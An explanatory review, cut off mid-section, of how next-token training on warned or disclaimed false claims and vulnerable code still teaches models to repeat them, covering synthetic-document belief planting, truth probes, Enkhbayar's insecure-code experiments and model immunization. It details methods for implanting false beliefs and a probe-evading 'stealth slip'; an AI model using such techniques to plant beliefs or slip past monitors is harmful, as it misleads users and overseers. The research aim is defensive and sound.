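# Training language models on what is false or unwanted without teaching them to repeat it

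## What the training loss rewards when a text says that something is false

A good deal of the text that large language models learn from describes false claims or conduct that nobody wants a model to copy. A fact-check quotes the rumour it corrects, for example, and a security manual prints the vulnerable code. Developers also write such texts on purpose, hoping to teach a model that some claim is wrong or some behaviour is off limits. But the usual training method raises the probability of the words in the training text, including those that state the false claim. Training on a warning may therefore make a model more likely to produce the claim or behaviour it was warned about.

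Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this. Some label the bad text, some leave the bad words out of the loss or train the model to give them lower probability, and some use training that contrasts a good answer with a bad one. Others try to erase the unwanted knowledge afterwards, or train on replies to a falsehood instead of the falsehood itself. These methods all depart from the same standard objective, so it helps to know how a warning affects training under that objective and what would count as teaching a model that something is false.

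### Tokens, logits and the loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

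Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and then finetune it, or train it further, on a smaller and more specialised set. Finetuning commonly uses instructions paired with good responses, or pairs of answers that people have marked as better and worse. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin point out, for example, that a model has to pick up some arithmetic to predict the word after "The square root of 4 is". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) even describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

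Pretraining and instruction finetuning both minimize the next-token loss (also called cross-entropy loss). At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. One looks up the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for every other token, and averages the negative logs. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower this average. At every position the model receives the real preceding text, even if it would have predicted something else. The formula does not take into account whether the sentence is true.

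### A warning and the claim after it

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let w be the warning "The following claim is false:" and let c be the claim "Cakes bake best at 450°F". Then

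log p(w, c) = log p(w) + log p(c | w).

Training on this text raises the probability of writing the warning and the probability of writing the claim after the warning. The loss on this text doesn't include the probability of writing the claim on its own, or as an answer to someone who asks about oven temperatures.

Suppose two models both give the claim a probability of 0.9 after the warning. When asked an ordinary question about baking, one again gives the claim 0.9, while the other gives it 0.01. Only the second has learned what the trainer intended, but both have the same loss on warning-framed text, which contains the claim along with a statement that it is false. If the training set also includes ordinary baking questions with correct answers, the first model will have a higher loss on them. A finetuning set made up entirely of warnings has no such examples to separate the two models.

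The order of the claim and the correction also matters. If the claim comes first, the sum becomes log p(c) + log p(w | c), and the model is trained to predict the claim without a warning in its context. This directly raises p(c), which the trainer wanted to lower or leave unchanged. An article that states a rumour in its headline and debunks it in the third paragraph has this form.

What happens to the claim without its warning depends on how far a change made in one context spreads to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for this kind of spread. Take one small training step on a prompt x with answer y. The log-probabilities that the model gives to answers on a different prompt x′ then change by approximately

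−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, the direction of change in those logits that raises the loss fastest. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a weight change that moves the logits on x also moves those on x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

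Let x be a question with the warning attached and x′ the same question without it. The two prompts share most of their words, which is a reason to expect a large K. But pretraining text contains many uses of words like "false" and "myth", and a model that processes the text after such words differently could have a smaller K. We can't tell from the algebra which effect is larger, so it has to be tested by training a model.

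### Four answers to one question

Suppose a question has four possible answers. The model initially assigns a probability of 0.20 to A, the false claim, 0.50 to B, the truth, 0.25 to C, a different falsehood, and 0.05 to D, the remaining answer. The training text gives A as the answer.

A next-token training step moves the logits in proportion to x* − p, where x* is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all the others. Welleck and colleagues give this gradient for comparison with their unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of a chosen token. For A, the value is 1 − 0.20 = +0.80, and for each other token it is minus that token's probability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts its analysis of finetuning from the same single-token case. The last column below shows the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming that training can change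 the logits directly.

| Answer | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the false claim | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.220 |
| B, the truth | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.482 |
| C, another falsehood | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.247 |
| D, a remaining answer | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.050 |

A's probability rises by about 0.020, and about 0.018 of that comes from B, the true answer, which loses the most because it had the most probability to lose. The push on A weakens as training goes on. Once A's probability has reached 0.90, its logit rises in proportion to only 0.10.

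Now suppose that the training text put a warning before A, that the model began with the same four probabilities with and without the warning, and that K is a single number k. The logits for the unwarned question then move by k times the third column. If k = 1, the full update carries over and the model becomes more likely to assert A, while k = 0 leaves its answer to the unwarned question unchanged. For training on "A is false" to make the model less likely to assert A elsewhere, k must be negative. The loss on the warned text is the same in all three cases.

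### Four things a trainer might get

Suppose a method lowers the probability of A on the plain question from 0.20 to 0.02. If the lost probability all goes to C, raising it to 0.43, the model gives the true answer exactly as often as before. "The model no longer repeats the claim" can therefore describe several different outcomes, which the literature does not always distinguish.

Disbelief means that the model treats the claim as false when it answers, reasons and acts. It gives 350°F when asked about cakes, and if it writes software for an oven, it uses 350°F there too. Avoidance is much weaker. It means only that the model does not produce the claim, whatever it represents internally. The model may decline to answer, change the subject or offer C. Ignorance means that the model has no information about the claim, so it can neither assert it with confidence nor refute it. An ignorant model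 can look like one that disbelieves until a user brings up the rumour and asks what is wrong with it.

The remaining possibility, that the model understands something but does not produce it, is often the aim when the target is a behaviour. Vulnerable code is not false, so disbelief hardly applies to it. A useful programming assistant should be able to find such code in other people's work and explain the danger, but should not write it. Erasing the assistant's knowledge of the vulnerability would make it bad at reviewing code.

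### Measuring belief by planting it

The most developed tests for telling these outcomes apart come from researchers who were trying to make models believe falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all support one chosen claim. They begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. A language model proposes types of document (news stories, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The main runs trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

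The team planted 24 false facts, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility. They ranged from invented events dated after the model's training data ended to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, the team also tried using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to argue for the fact, and directly editing the stored association inside the network.

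Their first tests of belief depth check whether the model uses the claim it was trained on. In downstream tasks, the model does a job where the claim is relevant, such as coding a smart oven after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Questions about causal implications cover the claim's consequences, such as the safety rules of a commercial bakery, without mentioning the claim itself. Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions, test more distant consequences. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model judges whether each response fits the false version or the true one.

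In a separate group of tests, the experimenters press the model to reject the planted claim. They tell the model that someone has just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They show it a passage asserting the claim and ask what is false in it. They also have another model argue against the claim over four turns of debate.

Models seemed to accept a fact given in the system prompt and used it well, but they often gave it up when challenged. Beliefs planted by finetuning on synthetic documents mostly survived, except where they contradicted basic knowledge, and the finetuned models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Pressure tests are needed because direct questions alone cannot distinguish pretence from belief. In a control experiment, the team instructed a model to pretend that the fact was true. It scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice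 questions, but did not keep up the pretence when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning.

The next-token loss can instil a belief when every document agrees, largely regardless of who is speaking. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, belief hardly changed, while consistency and direct statement of the claim made a large difference. That is a discouraging sign for warnings, which are also cues about how far to trust a text. Disclaimers at the top of the documents weakened belief only in the most implausible facts.

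The same tests can detect disbelief, with the desired result reversed, but the belief rate can be misleading. It excludes answers the judge marks as ambiguous, so a model could evade every question without affecting it. On questions about events after the training cutoff, the finetuned model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%, and the published rates cover only the remaining answers. Measuring avoidance therefore requires separate counts of refusals and evasions. Ignorance can also distort the rates. The original model couldn't have known about those events, and it often chose the false version because it was more plausible.

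The passage-checking test comes closest to measuring understanding, but one result gives reason not to rely on any single test. A model trained on the inverse cube law correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it, yet still applied it when solving physics problems.

Slocum and colleagues also measured, separately from belief, how often a model brought up the subject of the planted fact in loosely related conversations, whether or not it gave the false version. Without countermeasures, training on synthetic documents raised that rate well above the original model's. For example, a model trained on an invented success story for the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when asked how to choose a career in health policy. When asked to name something false it had recently learned, a model sometimes named the planted fact, and it did so about as often when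 asked for something true. Training had therefore made the subject prominent without marking it as true or false. Training on warnings could have the same effect, so that a model disbelieves a claim but still talks about it far too much.

### Looking inside the model

Since a model can learn to act as if something were true, researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false general-knowledge statements and applied it to the planted claims. For most of the facts, except the most outlandish, it classified the false version as true and the original truth as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though their apparent belief did not hold up in debate. A standard truth probe is therefore weak evidence of belief on its own.

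They then built a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, included 20 facts it had already learned, and searched for any direction in the activations that separated true from false, always testing each probe on a fact it had not been trained on. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every event after the training cutoff. The paper cautions that a probe classifying a fact as false does not show that the model disbelieves it. One probe responded partly to how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so it may have detected the style of the training data.

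*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a more direct sign of disbelief. It uses a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they point towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surface in the middle layers while a model processes an answer. In the original model, these words surfaced well above the baseline when the prompt contained a false fact. In a model finetuned on synthetic documents, they surfaced for other falsehoods but not for the one it had been taught. If a warning had made a model disbelieve a claim, we would expect these words to surface well above the baseline for that claim.

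Sutradhar and Roger also use a strict test for whether a model behaves as if it believes a fact. An answer passes only if it acts on the fact and never cites the prompt as its source, in either the reasoning or the reply. The untrained model almost always went along with the fact but cited the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of its answers passed, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand other facts, though the trained model still gave way under push-back more often than models finetuned on the single fact. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, and they note that the behavioural scores are then harder to trust because the model was trained directly on what they measure. The same concern applies to a method that penalises a model for saying A, if the only evidence that the method works is that the model no longer says A.

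### Why one improbable sentence proves little

A model may assign a tiny probability to "Cakes bake best at 450°F" even if it believes the claim, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added. Five tokens at 0.5 each give 0.03, and ten give 0.001. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), which studies how models judge "if … then" statements, compared sentence probabilities with the ratings that models gave when asked outright how probable a statement was. The correlation was positive but weak.

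A sentence's probability also depends on its wording. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats that probability as a mixture of how likely anyone is to express the message and how well the sentence follows the grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the faulty "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. The paper is about grammar, but the same problem arises with truth. A true sentence can be improbable because it is too obvious or too obscure for anyone to write down. A model can also give a false claim a low probability in one phrasing and still readily repeat it in another, such as "preheat the oven to 450°F" in a recipe.

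Hu and colleagues recommend comparing sentences that differ in a single respect, which cancels much of the interference. For beliefs, that means comparing the true and false answers to the same question, worded identically except for the fact at issue. Such comparisons are informative. Before any finetuning, the probability that a model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted fairly well how deeply Slocum and colleagues could later implant that false belief, and it was a better predictor than the model's own plausibility rating. But these comparisons cover only one kind of question. The inverse cube model would have looked sound if tested only by asking it to find errors in a text, and unsound if tested only on physics problems.

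## Warnings placed around vulnerable code and false facts

Insecure code is convenient for testing warnings because one can check a program for a known flaw without working out what the model believes. One common flaw is SQL injection, where a program pastes user input into a database command, so an attacker can type a command of their own. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) finetuned a model on code that had flaws like this and was surrounded by warnings not to use it, then asked the model for ordinary code.

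### Vulnerable code under a warning

Enkhbayar compared five kinds of training text using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. The first set presented vulnerable code as if it were correct. The second put vulnerable code inside warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE", in passages that taught what to avoid. The third explained the flaws in prose without showing any code. The fourth contained indirect mentions, including fiction about hackers and news stories about data breaches. The fifth, the control, contained only secure code. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into each set, so the material under test made up a small fraction of the whole.

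The test prompts were new to the model and asked for things like database queries, file operations and login systems. Enkhbayar counted how many outputs contained vulnerable code and how many contained the warning text from training. The counts in the third column below assume 30 outputs per condition, which fits the percentages, though Enkhbayar doesn't give the number.

| Training text | Outputs with vulnerable code | Count out of 30 | Outputs with the warning text |
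|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 16.7% | 5 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, shown directly | 83.3% | 25 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code inside warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 10 | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 7 | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 3 | 0% |

After training on vulnerable code that came with warnings, the model wrote vulnerable code 23 out of 30 times, up from 5 out of 30 before. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 100,000 times. Despite the small sample, this is good evidence that a model can learn to write vulnerable code from examples that carry a warning.

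Enkhbayar goes further and concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because 83.3% and 76.7% did not differ significantly. The evidence for this is much weaker. Thirty is the smallest number of outputs that could produce all six rates of vulnerable code, though the 12% in the last column would need a larger number, such as 60. With 30 outputs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 14, and with 60, from a reduction of 21 points to an increase of 8. Enkhbayar used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With 30 outputs per condition, the difference would not have been significant on this test even if the warnings had cut the rate from 83.3% to 60%. Enkhbayar also reports no repeated training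 runs, so we don't know how much the rates vary between runs.

The lower rates are uncertain too. Training on prose about vulnerabilities seems to double the original rate, but chance would produce a gap of 10 against 5 about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the prose and the warned code, 10 against 23. We would also expect that gap from the next-token loss, since the prose contained no vulnerable code for the model to learn to predict.

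### The copied warnings

The warning-trained model included the warning text in every output, but only 76.7% of its outputs contained vulnerable code. In the rest, the warning was on code without the flaw. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the model had learned a fixed template and was not interpreting the warning.

Because the loss covers the warning as well as the code, training taught the model to write both. When asked for a database query, the model produced a warning along with the code, as in its training data. The 76.7% is therefore a rate for code that comes with a warning, which also limits what we can learn from the experiment about whether vulnerable code spreads to replies without one. Blocking the warning text during generation and counting again could measure that, but Enkhbayar does not report such a test.

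The figure of 100% is also odd because a model trained on next-token loss tends to reproduce the proportions of its training data. If code with warnings made up a small fraction of the answers to requests like those in the test, warnings should have appeared in a small fraction of the outputs. Perhaps the test prompts resembled the requests answered with such code, while the clean code answered other kinds of requests. In that case, training taught the model to answer a request for a database query with a warning followed by a vulnerable query.

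Enkhbayar's own explanation is similar to this one, that a language model learns which text follows which, not why the writer put it there. But the experiment doesn't show that the model couldn't tell good code from bad. Testing that would require asking the model whether a given piece of code was safe.

Seeing vulnerable code in a prompt seems to affect a model much less than training on it. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested models with 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 types of flaw. Researchers put either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a function in a model's prompt, then examined the code the model wrote. The models mostly did not reproduce a flaw after seeing one example of it, and those that saw repaired code did no better. The comparison with Enkhbayar's results is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the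 weight updates cause the problem.

### Features shared by warned and unwarned code

To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar examined the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, for which sparse autoencoders were already available. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite the activations at one layer as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular language or type of code. The autoencoder used here had about 16,000 features and covered layer 20.

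Enkhbayar compared the features that were active while the model wrote vulnerable code directly, vulnerable code with a warning, and secure code. Feature 8684, which a public catalogue associates with code execution, had values between 150 and 180 in both vulnerable cases and below 20 for secure code. It was one of 47 strongly active candidates, which Enkhbayar then filtered by comparing each with an artificial decoy, allowing for about one false find in every ten features kept. Eleven passed, including 8684. A linear probe trained only on the direct outputs also classified the warned outputs as vulnerable code, with 100% confidence.

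Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents describing a vulnerability and writing one in the same way, and so learns the same thing from both. But the warned text and the direct text both contain vulnerable code, so any model that can recognise an SQL injection should have features that respond to it in both places, even one that reviews code well and never writes the flaw itself. It would be more informative to know whether another feature separates the two cases, and whether it affects the code that follows. A probe trained only on direct outputs can't find such a feature, because its training data contained no warned text.

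In another test, the probe also gave strange scores, 0.99 for secure code that began immediately and about 0.10 for vulnerable code that followed a conversational opening such as "Here is an example". Enkhbayar calls this a "stealth slip" and treats it as a way for bad outputs to get past monitoring. A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned to detect replies that start with code. If so, its perfect score on the warned outputs is little evidence that it detects vulnerability.

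### Holding features at zero

Enkhbayar next tried to remove the behaviour by holding features at zero. Holding them at zero while the finished model generated text left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, and multiplying them by two or by five made no significant difference. But when Enkhbayar held the features at zero during finetuning, the rate fell to 0%. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, also fell, by an amount Enkhbayar describes as modest.

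Enkhbayar's explanation is that finetuning spreads the habit over many features, so the others can compensate when a few are missing. If a feature is instead held at zero during training, weights that take their input from it receive no update through it, because a weight's update is proportional to the activation it multiplies. The association then has to form elsewhere, if it forms at all.

That makes the result plausible, but two tests are missing. Enkhbayar doesn't report a run with randomly chosen features held at zero, which would show whether these particular features mattered or whether any disruption of this size would have stopped the model from learning the pattern. Enkhbayar also doesn't report whether the treated model could still recognise vulnerable code, so a rate of 0% could mean that it avoids writing the flaw or that it knows less about it.

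The tests of prompting are harder to interpret. Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts and reports that instructions to be secure, to act as a security expert or to reason before coding had no effect. But the rate of vulnerable code started at 7% in these tests, compared with 76.7% in the main experiment, so a good prompt had little room to lower it. Telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate to 20%, and telling it that its training might be compromised lowered the rate to 0%. If these figures also come from 30 outputs each, they correspond to 2, 6 and 0 vulnerable programs, and chance could easily account for the differences.

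Enkhbayar acknowledges that these results cover only code and models of at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers who studied how to plant false beliefs ran a test on factual claims with a much larger model.

### Disclaimers on false documents

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether planting a belief would still work if the model could tell that its training documents were false. An appendix to their paper describes what happened when they put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. They tried three wordings:

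- A generic disclaimer described the document as synthetic text "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false".
- A specific disclaimer added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts of it were false.
- A deliberately conspicuous one announced "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The team then removed the disclaimers and measured belief in three ways. They asked the model open questions about the subject, gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and asked it whether a complete true account or a complete false one was more likely.

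All three disclaimers reduced the model's belief in what the team calls egregious falsehoods, such as the claims that honeybees can break the sound barrier, that New Zealand has a third main island, and that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. The disclaimers made little or no difference for subtler falsehoods. After training, the model still tended to accept, for instance, that Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane from the air, or that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The results appear as bar charts without printed values, so the size of the effects is less clear than the overall pattern.

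The team repeated the test with synthetic conversations, putting the disclaimer at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The pattern was the same, although the disclaimer in the user's message weakened belief slightly more.

These results are more direct evidence about spread than Enkhbayar's. The test questions looked nothing like the training documents and carried no disclaimer, but the model still answered many of them as if the false story were true. For plausible claims, what the model learned from text marked as false carried over to unmarked questions, so k, in the notation of the previous section, was well above zero.

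When Slocum and colleagues showed the model the documents with their disclaimers and asked whether they were trustworthy, it readily identified them as false. They suggest that either the model does not use this ability during training, or it recognises the documents as false and absorbs their content anyway. The team also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before using that technique to plant a fact, but the fact took hold just as well.

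The training loss offers a partial explanation. When the same sentence opens every document, the model soon predicts it with near certainty, and from then on the sentence contributes almost nothing to training. The body of each document is different, so it keeps pushing the model towards the false story. Since every document about the claim has the disclaimer, the model is never trained on a case in which the story changes because the disclaimer is missing, and it can lower its loss without learning that the story depends on the disclaimer.

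A contrasting case supports this account. Sutradhar and Roger wanted belief to depend on the prompt, so they began each training document with its false fact inside a tag. The documents covered many different facts, so the tagged fact helped to predict the rest of the document, and the model learned to use it. As they added more facts to the training set, belief in whichever fact the prompt contained kept rising. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, however, even the specific disclaimer summarised the same story each time. No one has yet tested whether disclaimers would work better if the training set also contained similar documents that were true and had no disclaimer.

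### Telling the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one change that kept a model from adopting a false belief. They trained the model on synthetic conversations under a system prompt that told the false story, labelled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true while talking to the user. When they removed the system prompt and asked about the subject, the model did not hold the belief, whether the claim was absurd or plausible.

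The instruction worked less well on documents. When placed at the top of each document, it prevented belief in the egregious falsehoods but did not completely prevent belief in the plausible ones. It also substantially weakened belief when the model had to compare the two accounts. The conversational format seems to matter, perhaps because developers have already trained these models to follow system prompts and play roles in conversation.

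Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed the model's role-playing behaviour and left its ordinary, truthful behaviour alone, but they did not look inside the model to confirm this. It would explain why instructions to pretend worked where disclaimers failed. An instruction to pretend gives a reason for the confident false statements that follow, while a disclaimer only labels them false. The model can therefore learn to predict the false answers as obedience to the instruction, without changing what it says otherwise.

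The original model had already learned how the Kansas vote turned out, and training on the false version under a "pretend" instruction preserved that knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that such training can teach a model that a claim is false if the model hadn't already learned this.

### Small doses of labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Position Paper*, recommend deliberately including falsehoods in the training data rather than keeping them all out. Their proposal, "model immunization", borrows from psychological inoculation theory, which holds that people resist persuasion better if they have already met a weakened form of it. Fact-checked false claims would make up 5 to 10% of the finetuning tokens, and each would be explicitly labeled as false and paired with the correct answer.

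As safeguards, the proposal calls for developers to store the false claims separately from other data and record where each one came from, so that nobody mistakes them for facts. Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels, training on the claims would harm the model instead of protecting it. The claims should also cover many subjects, languages and styles of misinformation. The researchers hope that a model will learn to recognise the typical forms of misinformation, such as a question that assumes something false or a citation of a study that doesn't exist, and not just the individual claims.

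To test the idea, they paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections and mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so the corrected claims made up 5% of the examples. They finetuned four open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on 200 false claims that were not in the training set. On average, the models rejected 45.8% of these claims before the training and 76.0% afterwards. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by half a point.

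The team also varied the dose for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Share of labelled falsehoods | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

The model gets most of the benefit by 5%, and at 20% it has lost more than three points of general knowledge. The steady rise suggests that the labelled claims caused at least part of the improvement. It is unclear how much, because the 0% comparison is the original model, not one finetuned on the truthful answers alone.

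A more serious problem is that the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that called everything false would score 100%. The training could well encourage this, since every claim it presented for judgement was false and came with a correction. Raza and colleagues recognise the danger and mention that a model trained on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all. Measuring the problem would require a matching set of true claims. The gain on TruthfulQA is some reassurance, but a model that tended to contradict popular beliefs would also do better on that test.

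The same doubt applies to the evidence of generalisation. A model trained only on health misinformation rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues interpret this as partial transfer of a skill for spotting misinformation, but a habit of saying "false" would also transfer.

### What the correction changes

This proposal relies on the kind of label that failed in the other two studies, but different text follows the label. In Enkhbayar's warned examples, the model learned to write the vulnerable code, and in the disclaimed documents it learned to write hundreds of words elaborating the false story. A correction pair for the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F would instead go on to state that the right temperature is 350°F. Training on that pair makes the model more likely to produce the true answer when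 it sees the false one, which is what the trainer wants.

Raza and colleagues also say their objective penalises the model for repeating a false claim. They give no formula for this penalty, and ordinary supervised finetuning doesn't include one. If the loss covers the false claim as well as the correction, training will still raise the probability that the model writes the claim.

The amount of exposure also differs greatly. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerged after roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one falsehood, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The immunization experiment used one short pair per claim, which may be too little to plant a belief even without a label. Raza and colleagues did not train a model on the same claims without labels, or with labels but no corrections, so their results can't separate the effects of the label, the correction and the limited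 exposure. They also did not test whether finetuning made the models more likely to produce any of the 1,611 claims when writing freely.

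## Retracted papers and accounts of misbehaving AI in training data

The warnings and disclaimers in those experiments were right next to the text they referred to. In ordinary training data, a correction to a false claim often appears in a separate document, if it appears at all. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, but copies of the paper stay online and other researchers keep citing its results.

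### Asking models about retractions

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave the models each article's title and abstract, with no web access, and asked whether the journal had retracted it. GPT OSS 120B wrongly said no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

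The models had learned something about the retractions. Given the titles and abstracts of sound articles, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 answers, so their 12 to 18% success rate on retracted articles is well above guessing. They also tended to recognise the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of them, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one. But the reasons they gave for a retraction were usually at least partly wrong.

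When the models answered no, they often gave the reason that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that their answers were based on the prompt and not on what they had learned in training. Training on a retraction notice teaches a model to predict the word "retracted" in the context of a notice, which may have little effect on its answer when the context is an abstract. Thelwall considers a similar explanation, that models store the information in a form that a title and abstract don't easily retrieve, but doesn't test it.

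Models seem even less likely to mention a retraction if nobody asks. For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea had ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Models can also associate negative information with the wrong thing. Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and 50 of his sound papers. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers,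 but only about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt. They may have learned to associate retraction with the author more than with particular papers.

### Corrections that never reach the corpus

A model can't learn from a correction notice that isn't in its training data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched public training datasets for texts that an official body had later corrected. One dataset, EurlexResources, contains European Union laws as first published. Of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could check in it, 1,989 (95.5%) were still uncorrected, and Gracia found none of the official corrections in the files examined. Some of the errors change what the law requires. For example, the French text of a directive on working time says that employers must keep records for at least one year, but the corrected version says two.

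Gracia also looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large corpus of scientific articles, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Other papers keep repeating the findings. In a separate random sample of about 400 retracted papers, 53% were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. Claude, an AI model, did the reading and classification for the study, and the only human check was a law student's review of some examples.

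Gracia tested what five models had learned about the corrected laws by asking them 59 questions whose answers depended on the correction. The models gave neither version in 57% of their replies. In the rest, they chose the erroneous version 45% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Showing them the original and corrected passages side by side hardly helped. But when each passage came with its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected one 99 to 100% of the time.

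Similarly, three articles in Thelwall's set of supposedly sound papers had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine answers when they had the full text. Models can clearly use a label in the prompt but, as Gracia points out, this doesn't show how the same label would affect them in training data.

These results don't prove that next-token training ignores corrections, because they don't isolate the effect of the training objective. The training data may have contained none of the notices, or one copy of each notice and hundreds of repetitions of the paper's findings. It is also uncertain whether the datasets influenced the answers. Gracia predicted that a model trained on the legal dataset would prefer the erroneous passages more often than the model it was built from, but it did not (53.0% against 54.6%). An experiment that isolated the objective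 would train copies of one model on the same papers, add the notices to the data for only some copies, and vary how often the findings appear for each notice.

### Training on the truth after a falsehood

If a model has already learned a false claim, developers can try to remove it by unlearning, or they can continue training the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested the second approach in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained models on short false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matched controls on true statements in the same positions.

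They measured the effect with direct questions and with a game. In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, but the model doesn't see it. The model answers seven true-or-false questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule tolerates one wrong answer.

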